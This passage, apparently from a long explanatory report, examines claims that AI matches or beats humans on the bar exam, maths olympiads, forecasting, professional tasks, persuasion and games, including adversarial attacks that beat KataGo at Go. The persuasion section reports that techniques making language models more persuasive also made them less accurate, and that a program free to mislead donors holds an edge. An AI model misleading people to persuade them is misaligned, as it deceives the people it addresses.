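Scores on the harder replacement benchmarks are also nearing the maximum. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, which cuts the expected score from random guessing from 25% to 10%. Stanford HAI reported that by early 2026 the top 15 models all scored at least 87%, within about four points of one another. A few errors in the answer key or some leaked questions could easily account for differences that small. Outsiders can rarely check for leaks, because they can't see the training data. In 2025, critics accused Meta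 of training Llama 4 on benchmark test data, which the company disputed.

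## Examinations, olympiads, forecasting and professional work

Researchers who build a question-answering benchmark have to recruit people for the human baseline, and many have spent little on it. Licensing exams and competitions are a much better starting point because they already have scores from thousands of people who prepared for months and badly wanted to do well. But a developer still has to choose which of those people to compare a model with, and a high score may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

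### The bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which law graduates in most American states must pass before they can practise. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile. GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored around the 10th.

The Uniform Bar Exam takes two days. Half of the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and the other half from six essays and two longer tasks, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the test procedure and reports a total of 297 for GPT-4, one point below OpenAI's figure. The pass mark varies by state from 260 to 273, so GPT-4's score would pass in every state that uses the exam.

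GPT-4's reported bar exam percentile is much less well supported than its pass. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, identified a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois as the likely source. On that chart, 300 points was the 90th percentile.

February is an unusual time to take the bar exam. Most graduates take it in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters do much worse, and the median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4's score with other groups as well:

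| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The first two rows come from Illinois charts, and the other two are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-time scores follow a bell curve with an average of 287.6. About 62% of that curve lies below GPT-4's score and 31% below the usual pass mark of 270, so among the people who passed, GPT-4's percentile is:

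**(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%**

(Martínez's abstract gives 48 instead. That is the figure in one of the paper's tables for a score of 300, so 45 is probably right.)

The bottom right figure, 15, is the least reliable. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam. Some of them would have passed because of good multiple-choice scores, so GPT-4's written work probably ranked a little higher than 15 among people who passed.

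The right comparison group depends on the claim. First-time candidates are best for a general claim about "test takers", because each person is counted once and people who have already failed are excluded. People who passed are better for a comparison with new lawyers. Using February candidates is hard to defend for either purpose. Percentiles above the pass mark also mean less on this exam than on a university entrance test, since a candidate gains almost nothing by scoring 320 instead of 270.

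### How firm is the score itself?

Martínez reran the multiple-choice half, and GPT-4 answered 75.6% of questions correctly, compared with 75.7% in the original study and an average of about 68% for people. But the result depended on the prompt. GPT-4 scored 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when given worked examples and a carefully written prompt, the difference between the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates. Human candidates can take courses in exam technique, but their scores don't depend in this way on how someone else words a prompt.

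The written half of the bar exam is harder to check. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, marked GPT-4's answers themselves, knowing that a machine had written them. Official graders work from a detailed rubric and practise on 30 sample essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's answers with good answers that Maryland had published without their marks. They also split each question into parts and gave GPT-4 one part at a time, which produced more detailed answers than giving it the whole question. Two of the four researchers worked for Casetext, a legal software company.

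Katz and colleagues said they marked conservatively and that outside lawyers who saw samples gave marks at least as high. They also published all of GPT-4's essays, so readers can check the marks. Still, GPT-4 did much worse on other writing exams. OpenAI put it at about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and between the 8th and 22nd on a school exam in English literature. If the bar essays deserved 9 points fewer, their percentile among first-time candidates would fall from 42 to 24.

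According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. Their claim that GPT-4 passed is well supported, because the written half would have to lose about a fifth of its points to bring the total below 270. Martínez also agrees that it passed. Their case is weaker if they also mean to defend the 90th percentile. A fair summary is that GPT-4 did somewhat better than the typical first-time candidate, thanks to its multiple-choice answers.

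### When a test for people is given to a machine

Even a correct percentile wouldn't show how well GPT-4 could practise law. The bar exam is a rather poor measure of that for people too, because it covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state and uses multiple-choice questions, which aren't part of a lawyer's work. It works tolerably well as a filter because human candidates have also spent three years in law school, can ask a client what happened, and can remember the answer days later. Examiners don't need to test these abilities because nearly everyone who can pass the exam has them.

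A language model can pass an exam without the abilities that human candidates who pass usually have, and it can have faults that examiners never thought to look for. In June 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. The model involved was older than GPT-4, but Katz and colleagues warned that GPT-4 might also invent sources. Law graduates very rarely make up precedents, so the bar exam doesn't check for it.

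Psychologists have a more exact way to describe the problem. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply it to language models, using a standard model of how people answer test questions:

**answer to question i = αᵢ + λᵢ × ability + noise**

Here αᵢ reflects how easy the question is, and λᵢ how strongly the answer depends on the ability the test is meant to measure. Test designers estimate these numbers from the answers of a large sample of people. The test has *measurement invariance* between two groups if people of equal ability are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. Without it, equal total scores from the two groups can reflect quite different abilities.

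Katz and colleagues' results suggest that the bar exam questions that are hard for people aren't always hard for GPT-4. People find the law of evidence hard, averaging 65% on it compared with 71% on torts, the law of civil wrongs. GPT-4 got 85% on evidence and 65% on torts. With fewer than 30 questions per subject, each of GPT-4's scores has a margin of error of well over 10 points, so only its lead over people on evidence is clearly real.

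In OpenAI's own results, GPT-4 scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, an American mathematics contest, but only 30 on the AMC 10, an easier contest for younger students. Random guessing also earns 30 on average, since each of the 25 questions has five options and each correct answer is worth six points. A blank paper would have scored 37.5, because the contest gives 1.5 points for each unanswered question. Such a pair of results would be unusual for a student, although luck could explain much of the gap on tests this short.

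Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop new tests for it instead. Their case is strongest for tests of traits. On a personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, about half the questions are worded in reverse, so a program that gives the same answer to everything scores near 3 on every trait. Human averages are also close to 3, so a careless researcher could report that the program has a human-like personality.

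The argument is weaker for tests of knowledge. A model that answers 76% of bar questions correctly can answer most such questions, however it works internally. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the model is as good as a lawyer. Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that the purpose of an evaluation is to predict how a system will perform in use. This is a good standard for exam claims. A university looks at applicants' test scores because earlier students with high scores did well there. OpenAI had no such record for models that pass the bar exam, and it warned in the first lines of its report that GPT-4 was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

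A test designed for humans can also understate the test-taker's ability. Burden gives the example of a dog that scores zero on an intelligence test because it can't read. Similarly, a model can fail an exam because it can't see a diagram.

### Gold medals in mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. The problems are new every year, so a model can't simply have memorised the solutions.

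In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a score of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for a gold medal. Each company's model solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Both companies said their models worked within the contest's time limits and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems earned a silver-medal score, but people translated the problems into a formal language for them, and some solutions took up to three days.

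The IMO's own coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs by the same criteria as the students', and the IMO's president confirmed the score. OpenAI hired three former medallists, who marked each proof independently and had to agree. The choice of markers matters because both scores were exactly at the gold cutoff, so losing one point on any of the five proofs would have meant silver. However, OpenAI published its proofs for mathematicians to check, and a written proof leaves much less room for generous marking than a legal essay does. OpenAI's result is therefore believable, though DeepMind's was better verified.

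Neither kind of marking can establish how a company obtained the proofs. The organisers pointed out that they couldn't verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had been involved. The mathematician Terence Tao made a related point at the time: a team of students would do far better if it could try each problem many times, submit only its best attempt, and say nothing if all of them failed. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and somebody can recognise a correct proof. With 32 attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

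**1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%**

It is fair for a system to make many attempts and pick one itself, but if the company's staff pick, the score is partly theirs. The publicly available models that month did much worse. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, let Gemini 2.5 Pro make 32 attempts per problem and choose among them. It scored about 13 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal.

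A gold-medal score was also not superhuman in 2025, since about a tenth of the contestants got gold and five scored the full 42 points.

AFP reported in July 2026 that two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu, claimed perfect scores at that year's contest. These remain the companies' own claims unless the organisers confirm the marks, as they did for DeepMind. A perfect score would be a clear improvement on 35, but it could not show that a model is better than the best students, because some students also get full marks and no higher score is possible.

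### Forecasting

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, announced a "superhuman" forecasting program called FiveThirtyNine. The program used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search for news and estimate the probability of an event. On 177 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the site's crowd. The crowd's combined forecast is usually better than any single member's, so the researchers argued that a program as good as the crowd must be superhuman.

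The lead amounts to about one question. With 177 questions, the margin of error on each score is about five percentage points.

Accuracy is also a crude way to score forecasts. A forecaster who gives an event a 95% chance and one who gives it 55% are both "right" if it happens. Forecasters usually prefer the Brier score, in which lower is better:

**Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)²**

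The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. When an event happens, the confident forecaster above gets 0.0025 and the hesitant one 0.2025. Anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%.

The most serious objection was about leaked information. Researchers who test a program on past events have to hide everything that has happened since, which is hard. GPT-4o's training data was supposed to contain nothing after October 2023, but the AI researcher Danny Halawi found that the model could name the person who became Speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of that month. News searches can also reveal what happened, because an article dated before an event may have been updated afterwards or may contain a link to a later headline.

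Halawi then ran the program on 324 other questions, all of which had opened after November 2023. Its Brier score was 0.195, and the crowd's was 0.141. So the program was better than answering 50% every time, but its improvement on that was only half as large as the crowd's:

**(0.25 − 0.195) / (0.25 − 0.141) ≈ 0.5**

Forecasting questions ask about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have memorised the answers or find them with a search engine. This makes forecasting one of the few tests that developers can't contaminate, even by accident. However, researchers have to wait for the results. A program can also copy forecasts from a betting market, as human forecasters do, and one that only repeated the market's odds would look as skilled as the market.

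In October 2025, the best language model on ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101. A group of people with outstanding forecasting records did better, with a score of 0.081 (lower is better).

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting tournament that people and programs can enter. In summer 2025, a program from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants. In 2026, a program reportedly won one of the Cups. If so, the win is far better evidence than the 2024 claim, because the entrants forecast the same events without knowing how they would turn out.

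A single win involves a good deal of luck. The 2025 tournament had about 60 questions, and a few surprising outcomes can decide who finishes first. A program is also more likely to win when more programs enter. If a fifth of the entrants were programs, and they were exactly as good as the people, a program would win about one season in five. Several high finishes by the same program would be more convincing evidence of skill than one win.

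### Professional work

Researchers can test whether a model could do a job by giving it some of the work, rather than inferring this from an exam. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, did this for 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. Each professional also supplied a finished piece of work. The tasks took people about seven hours on average.

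For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the human's work with a model's, without being told which was which. A comparison took over an hour. The best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the experts rated as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI published this result even though a rival's model came first, which is some reassurance about bias.

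Because this figure counts ties as successes, parity is higher than 50%. If a model is exactly as good as people and a share *t* of comparisons are ties, its score will be:

**t + (1 − t) / 2**

If 10% of comparisons were ties, for example, a model equal to the humans would score 55%, not 50%. Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%, was therefore a little further behind than it appears.

The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a machine, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally included its own name. Appearance also mattered. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, which a client might reasonably care about more.

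Two experts who judged the same pair of work samples in GDPval agreed 71% of the time. If each expert independently picks the better sample with the same probability, that probability is about 82%. A model whose work was always better would then win only about 82% of its comparisons. This estimate is simplified, since it ignores ties and experts presumably agree more often when one sample is much better. Still, grader error makes very high GDPval scores hard to interpret, although Patwardhan and colleagues describe the measure as having no upper limit.

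Scores have since reached that region. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The company was evaluating its own models and had published the 220 tasks by then, but the increase is too large to be noise. On these tasks, experts now prefer the model's work, or consider it equal, in a clear majority of cases.

The tasks leave out a lot of what professionals do. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded:

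- manual work, and occupations in which less than 60% of the tasks are digital
- tasks that need specialist company software or personal data
- tasks that depend on talking to other people
- tasks that rely heavily on knowledge nobody has written down

Each request also supplied the necessary files and explained exactly what the client wanted, which is often the hard part to work out in a real office. To test how much this mattered, the researchers cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The researchers did not give the shorter instructions to human experts, who might also have done worse.

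A win rate also counts all losses equally. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. Most often they called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic. About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, it failed catastrophically on roughly one task in 55. There is no matching figure for the human professionals, who presumably make dangerous mistakes sometimes too.

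The need to check for such mistakes uses up most of the time that a model saves. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as people did. But suppose an expert reviews the model's work and redoes the task from scratch whenever it isn't good enough. With average times of 404 minutes for the task and 109 for the review, about 4.5 minutes for the model, and a 39% success rate, the gain in speed is:

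**404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) ≈ 1.12**

So the expert would work only 12% faster. At a success rate of 83%, with the same times, the expert would be about 2.2 times as fast. Even a model that never failed would make the expert less than four times as fast if people kept checking its work.

### Persuasion

Exams and office tasks need someone to grade them, but persuasion can be measured by what the other person does. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

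Both groups are strong human baselines because they are selected for their ability to persuade others and practise doing it. The donations are a better measure than a questionnaire because people can easily say they have changed their minds, while donating costs them money. The study therefore makes one of the more convincing claims that a machine has beaten experts, although it is a preprint and other teams should try to repeat it.

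How much a ratio of "nearly three times" matters in practice depends on how much the canvassers raised. The medium also matters, because canvassers normally work face to face or by phone, and a contest in typed messages would suit a language model far better than a doorstep conversation.

A fair comparison of human and AI persuasion would also report how many of each side's claims were true, because a canvasser who may not mislead donors is at a disadvantage against a program that does. In a study of nearly 77,000 people published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the techniques that made language models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

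## Why games fill the early lists

Games make up 8 of the 11 human-level milestones in the 2017 AI Index, 10 of the 15 in the 2018 edition and 11 of the 18 in the 2019 edition. These counts include *Jeopardy!* and poker, and treat the 49 Atari games as one entry. Without *Jeopardy!* and poker, the counts are 6, 8 and 9, which is still at least half of each list.

Most of the imbalance towards games comes from the older entries. All five milestones dated 2015 or earlier in the 2019 list are games, compared with 6 of the 13 dated 2016 or later.

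### What games offer

A game has fixed rules that determine the result, so nobody has to judge whether the machine did well. Critics could object to the raters in Microsoft's translation study, but they could not dispute that Logistello won six games of Othello in a row.

In 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, and he gave the game's clear rules as one reason to study it. But checkers and Go have equally clear rules. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), Ensmenger argues that researchers preferred chess because of what players had already built up around it. Players recorded their moves in a standard notation, which gave programmers a large supply of old games, openings and puzzles. Chess teachers also had rough values for the pieces, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen, which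 programs could use to score positions.

Chess players also had numerical ratings and a tournament circuit with rules for settling disputes. In 1967 MIT's MacHack Six became the first computer to beat a person in official tournament play. From then on, programmers could measure a machine's progress with the same ratings used for people. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's proposed computer chess as a general measure of how far AI was from its goals. A chess rating is far too narrow for that purpose, but researchers had no comparable number for conversation or common sense.

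Games also make practice easy. A program can play against itself much faster than real time, and the rules determine who won, so nobody has to label the results. Arthur Samuel's checkers programs were improving through self-play in the 1950s, according to the AI Index. OpenAI Five's 180 years of Dota 2 a day equals about 66,000 games running around the clock at normal speed. By contrast, a team that wants more pictures of skin cancer has to find more patients. Easy practice mainly explains the entries from 2015 onwards, though. Deep Blue relied on search and hand-built chess knowledge, and Watson trained on old *Jeopardy!* clues.

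Games are also good publicity. The 1997 match between Deep Blue and Kasparov had prizes of $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser, and *Newsweek* put it on the cover with the headline "The Brain's Last Stand". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote that year that he suspected big companies found chess easier to justify as publicity than as research. He gave no figures. The AI Index list offers little evidence that publicity drew companies to games in particular. Companies built the systems in almost the same share of game entries (8 of 11) as other entries (5 of 7), counting OpenAI as a company.

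Researchers wanted publicity too. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers arranged a game between him and the program MacHack, and he lost. Dreyfus had never claimed to be good at chess, so the result had no bearing on his criticism of AI. Researchers still used it for years to deflect that criticism.

Researchers' own tastes also favored games. The Computer History Museum argues that the founders of AI saw intelligence mainly as logic and problem-solving, and valued these above physical, emotional and social skills. Herbert Simon, one of those founders, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger describes how employers in the 1950s and 1960s deliberately recruited chess players as programmers, so many people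 in computing already liked the game and thought skill at it showed general intelligence.

### Chess as a fruit fly

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended spending expensive computer time on correspondence chess by calling chess the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. Few people care about fruit flies for their own sake, but geneticists experiment on them because a bottle holds a thousand, a new generation takes two weeks, and the findings often apply to other animals.

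Ensmenger takes the comparison further. Fruit flies were convenient for studying inheritance, so geneticists focused on it and neglected the development of embryos. He argues that chess similarly narrowed AI research by steering it towards one method of search.

Shannon had described two ways to program chess. One was to examine all the moves to a certain depth. The other, which he preferred, was to examine only the promising ones, as people do. No program can follow every line to the end of the game. With about 38 legal moves per turn and 84 turns in a typical game, there are more than 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of moves. The program therefore stops after a few moves and gives each position it has reached a score, which is high if White is doing well. It then works backwards using the minimax algorithm, which assumes that White always chooses the move with the highest score and Black the one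 with the lowest.

Suppose White has two possible moves. Black's replies to the first lead to scores of +1 and +4, and the replies to the second lead to −2 and +9. Black would pick +1 in the first case and −2 in the second, so White should play the first move even though the second could lead to +9. A refinement called alpha–beta pruning lets the program skip much of this work. Once it finds the −2, it can ignore Black's other replies to that move, because the move is already worse than the alternative.

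Shannon expected this kind of program to be slow and weak. But minimax was easy to program (one version from 1976 fitted into 1,024 bytes), it worked despite mistakes in the code, and it played better on every new generation of hardware. After the minimax program Chess 4.0 won the American computer championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned the selective approach.

McCarthy thought this was a loss for science. In *AI as Sport*, a book review published in *Science* the month after Deep Blue's 1997 win, he compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if researchers had concentrated on breeding flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

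McCarthy named three things that human players do and tournament programs had either stopped doing or never done. People ignore unpromising moves, reject a move if it resembles one that failed in a similar position, and divide the board into areas that they think about separately. To show why the third matters, he imagined chess on a board 32 squares wide. People would play almost as well as on a normal board, but a program that always considers the whole position couldn't look far ahead. He suggested tournaments with strict limits on computing power, such as one second per move on identical machines, so that programmers would have to rely on better ideas rather than faster chips.

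The review also contains the best defence of the programmers. Early selective programs sometimes discarded good moves, so programmers who wanted to win had a sound reason to switch to examining every move, which made the programs play better.

Go later provided a partial test of McCarthy's argument. He wrote that computers would have to be selective in Go, where a position can have up to 361 moves, and that dividing the board into parts was "absolutely necessary". AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, is evidence for the first claim, because it used a neural network to pick out promising moves. But DeepMind didn't program it to divide the board, so if that skill is necessary, AlphaGo must have learned it in training.

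Ensmenger was writing five years before AlphaGo's win, when the best Go programs were only as good as strong amateurs. He reported that many critics saw computer chess as a dead end, though he blamed minimax more than the game itself. He also reported that some researchers hoped Go would lead to more general methods. They were partly right, since Go did require a more general method, but the kind of neural network AlphaGo used had already worked well in image recognition.

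Ensmenger argues convincingly that minimax came to dominate computer chess. His evidence that chess came to dominate AI is weaker, since much of it concerns how often chess appears in the field's books, papers and publicity. That shows how famous computer chess was, but not how much of the field's money or staff it used. An anecdote in Science is evidence against his claim about AI. In the 1970s, McCarthy explained to a manager at DARPA, the American military's research agency, how a student's chess program contributed to pattern recognition in general. The manager gave in, but asked that the student's dissertation not acknowledge DARPA's support.

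### Tasks without a scoreboard

The people who compile these lists add their own selection effect, because they can include only tasks that someone has measured and a machine has succeeded at. The 2017 AI Index acknowledged that it tracked areas where progress had been good. In the same edition, the computer scientist Alan Mackworth warned against looking only where the data are easy to get.

This effect alone could fill a list mostly with games. Suppose machines have reached human level at half of 10 games and half of 40 other tasks. Every game has a clear measure, but only a tenth of the other tasks do. A list of the milestones that can be clearly measured will contain 5 games and 2 other tasks, so 71% of it will be games, even though machines are no better at games than at the other tasks.

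The compilers left out dialogue and common sense, among other abilities. In the 2018 edition by Shoham and colleagues, Francesca Rossi of IBM pointed out that question-answering systems couldn't sustain a conversation, and asked for ways to measure both abilities. One of her suggestions was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone isn't enough. GLUE, which the AI Index began tracking that year, includes a version of this test, so common sense had at least a partial measure by then. Dialogue is harder to fit into a timeline because, although chatbots can now hold long conversations, nobody could say when they became as good at it as people, or which person they beat.

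The same problem can arise within a single benchmark. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, with five tasks, including recognising a new character from one example, breaking a character into parts and inventing new characters. The 2019 AI Index reported that after three years, researchers had made notable progress on recognition but less on the other four. Brenden Lake, who created the challenge, said that it had no official leaderboard and that one for the whole challenge would be hard to design. Recognition has an obvious score, the share of right answers, which may have attracted more researchers to it. It may also just be the easiest of the five.

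### Moravec's paradox

Games may in fact have been easier for machines than other tasks. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests as well as an adult, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This observation is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has had a very long time to improve seeing and moving, so these skills are extremely sophisticated even though they feel effortless. Abstract reasoning, in his view, is recent and feels hard because people are not yet very good at it.

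*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example of multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s. People can easily mark each cat in a photograph, but programs did not match them at this until the 2010s.

The AI Index list fits the paradox quite well. Checkers and chess come about twenty years before ImageNet, and apart from Watson pressing its buzzer with a plunger, no entry requires a machine to handle physical objects. The 2018 edition did count industrial robot shipments, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that most of these robots contain little or no AI.

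In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it really describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. A list of milestones can't test it, because such lists leave out tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noticing that a light has come on, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. Without those tasks, the rest will seem to follow the paradox even if there is no connection between what people and machines find hard.

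A proper test would choose tasks without regard to what AI can do, then rate how hard each one is for people and for machines. Erdil's weaker claim is that difficulty for people is at best a poor guide to difficulty for machines. Until someone runs such a test, this is easier to defend than the claim that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa.

### Later charts and the return of games

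Games filled the milestone list but not the performance charts from the same years, which suggests the reason was not that AI could do little else. The chapter of the 2019 AI Index that contains the list also charts progress in classifying and generating images, recognising activities in videos, answering questions and translating, and none of its charts shows a game. The later charts that compare benchmark scores with a line marking human performance also contain almost no games.

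A milestone needs a date on which a machine beat somebody, and a match supplies one. Matches against changing opponents don't suit charts, which need a test that stays the same from year to year. Games are also useful to compilers who need scores for the whole range of human ability, and four of the six tasks that AI Impacts examined for this purpose are games.

Games came back as a way to test language models in August 2025, when Kaggle, Google's data-science competition site, launched Game Arena with Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Eight frontier AI models battle in chess for Game Arena's first tournament*, Google launched it because many models now get top scores on standard tests, and because a model may recognise a familiar task instead of solving a new one.

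*Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* reported that the opening event was a three-day chess exhibition between eight models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. OpenAI's o3 won. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* describes a separate, much larger comparison in which each pair of models played at least 40 matches using only text, without tools or any check that their moves were legal. For eight models, that would be at least 1,120 matches, which is far better evidence than a short exhibition of which model is stronger.

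Game Arena ranks models against one another, so winning it does not show that a model plays at a human level. One language model can beat another and still be much weaker than an ordinary chess program.

Google also argued that games resist saturation, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. They do in the sense that a player can always meet a stronger opponent, but ratings within a closed group are only relative. If all eight models improved by the same amount, their ratings wouldn't change, so the organisers would need outside opponents of known strength to measure progress. Games also offer some protection against memorised answers, because players soon reach positions that nobody has seen before. But a model could easily have learned chess openings, which are all over the web.

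Google announced plans in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* to add Go, poker and video games to Game Arena. By February 2026, Game Arena included Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and alliances, and the same two-player form of poker that Libratus and DeepStack played. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* presents chess as a test of reasoning, Werewolf as a test of social deduction and poker as a test of risk management.

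An analyst told SiliconANGLE that the chess tournament had only entertainment value, since companies want to know whether a model can automate their work. He also wondered whether developers would start training their models for these competitions. If they do, McCarthy's complaint about racing fruit flies will apply to language models too, and a high place in Game Arena will be weaker evidence of what a model can do elsewhere.

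## What a won game shows about other abilities

The AI Index states that its milestones "say nothing" about whether the systems generalise to other tasks. The answer may differ for a trained program and the method used to train it. A program may fail when somebody changes the game it learned, and it may be useless at any other task, but its developers may still be able to train a new program for another task by the same method. Game-playing programs have mostly performed badly after changes to their games, but some of the methods behind them have been used for very different tasks.

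### Go programs that lose to weak players

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, by three to none in May 2017. Between those matches, an updated version won 60 online games in a row against strong professionals, so luck can't explain its record. DeepMind retired AlphaGo after the Ke Jie match, but other programmers built stronger programs on the same principles. In these programs, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, a search looks ahead from the most promising moves, and the program improves by playing against itself. KataGo is the strongest of them that anyone can download.

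In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs purely to beat KataGo. They froze one version of KataGo and had a new program play against it repeatedly. When the new program looked ahead, it could query KataGo's network to predict the reply.

The new program first beat KataGo by tricking it into passing while it was behind under the strict scoring rules that computers use. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so KataGo lost. The trick worked 99.9% of the time against KataGo without look-ahead. Human players would have scored those games differently, and a simple ban on early passing stopped the trick completely.

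The next, much more serious attack let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching about 4,000 positions a move, which is already enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions a move, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. It often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until the move before it lost the ring.

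The program that beats KataGo with this attack loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the program's game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

A person would fall for this once and then watch out for it, while the frozen KataGo program couldn't learn from its losses. AlphaGo didn't learn during its matches either, and it very probably had the same weakness. Nobody outside DeepMind can test AlphaGo, but people have used the ring attack against at least four other strong Go programs.

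Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs by training new opponents against each repaired program:

| Repair | Positions searched per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added ring positions to its practice games | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training KataGo against ever newer attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| A program with a different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

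The first two repairs worked well against the attacks KataGo had practised on. The new opponents won with rings of a slightly different size or shape, which a person would find no harder to deal with. The repairs did make KataGo harder to attack. One opponent beat the version from the second row 81% of the time when that version searched 512 positions a move, but only 4% of the time at 4,096. More training might eventually remove the weakness, since ring positions made up well under 1% of KataGo's practice games in the first repair.

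A match record shows how well a program plays in the positions that come up against normal opponents. AlphaGo's wins justify calling it superhuman at Go against people who play normally, but they don't show that it had learned what a beginner learns about surrounded stones.

### Atari games made easier

Unlike Wang and colleagues, who left the rules of Go alone, Kansky and colleagues changed the game itself. In *Schema Networks* (2017), they trained a standard learning program called A3C on ordinary Breakout and then tested it on altered versions, including one with an extra wall in the middle. A3C did badly on these, although the ball behaved as before. Kansky's own program, which learned rules of cause and effect and used them to plan, beat it on every version. The comparison favored A3C by counting only its two best training attempts out of five, but A3C had to work from the pixels, while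 the other program received the positions of the objects.

A lower score on an altered game may just mean that the change made the game harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped the cars. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, and an earlier study had found that programs base their moves on that paddle instead of on the ball. The researchers kept the opponent's paddle still while the ball moved toward the program.

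They also had about 130 people each practise one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then play the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People did better on the altered version in 13 of 15 games. The learning program IMPALA lost more than half its score on the altered versions of 10 of the 15 games, and the other standard programs did worse.

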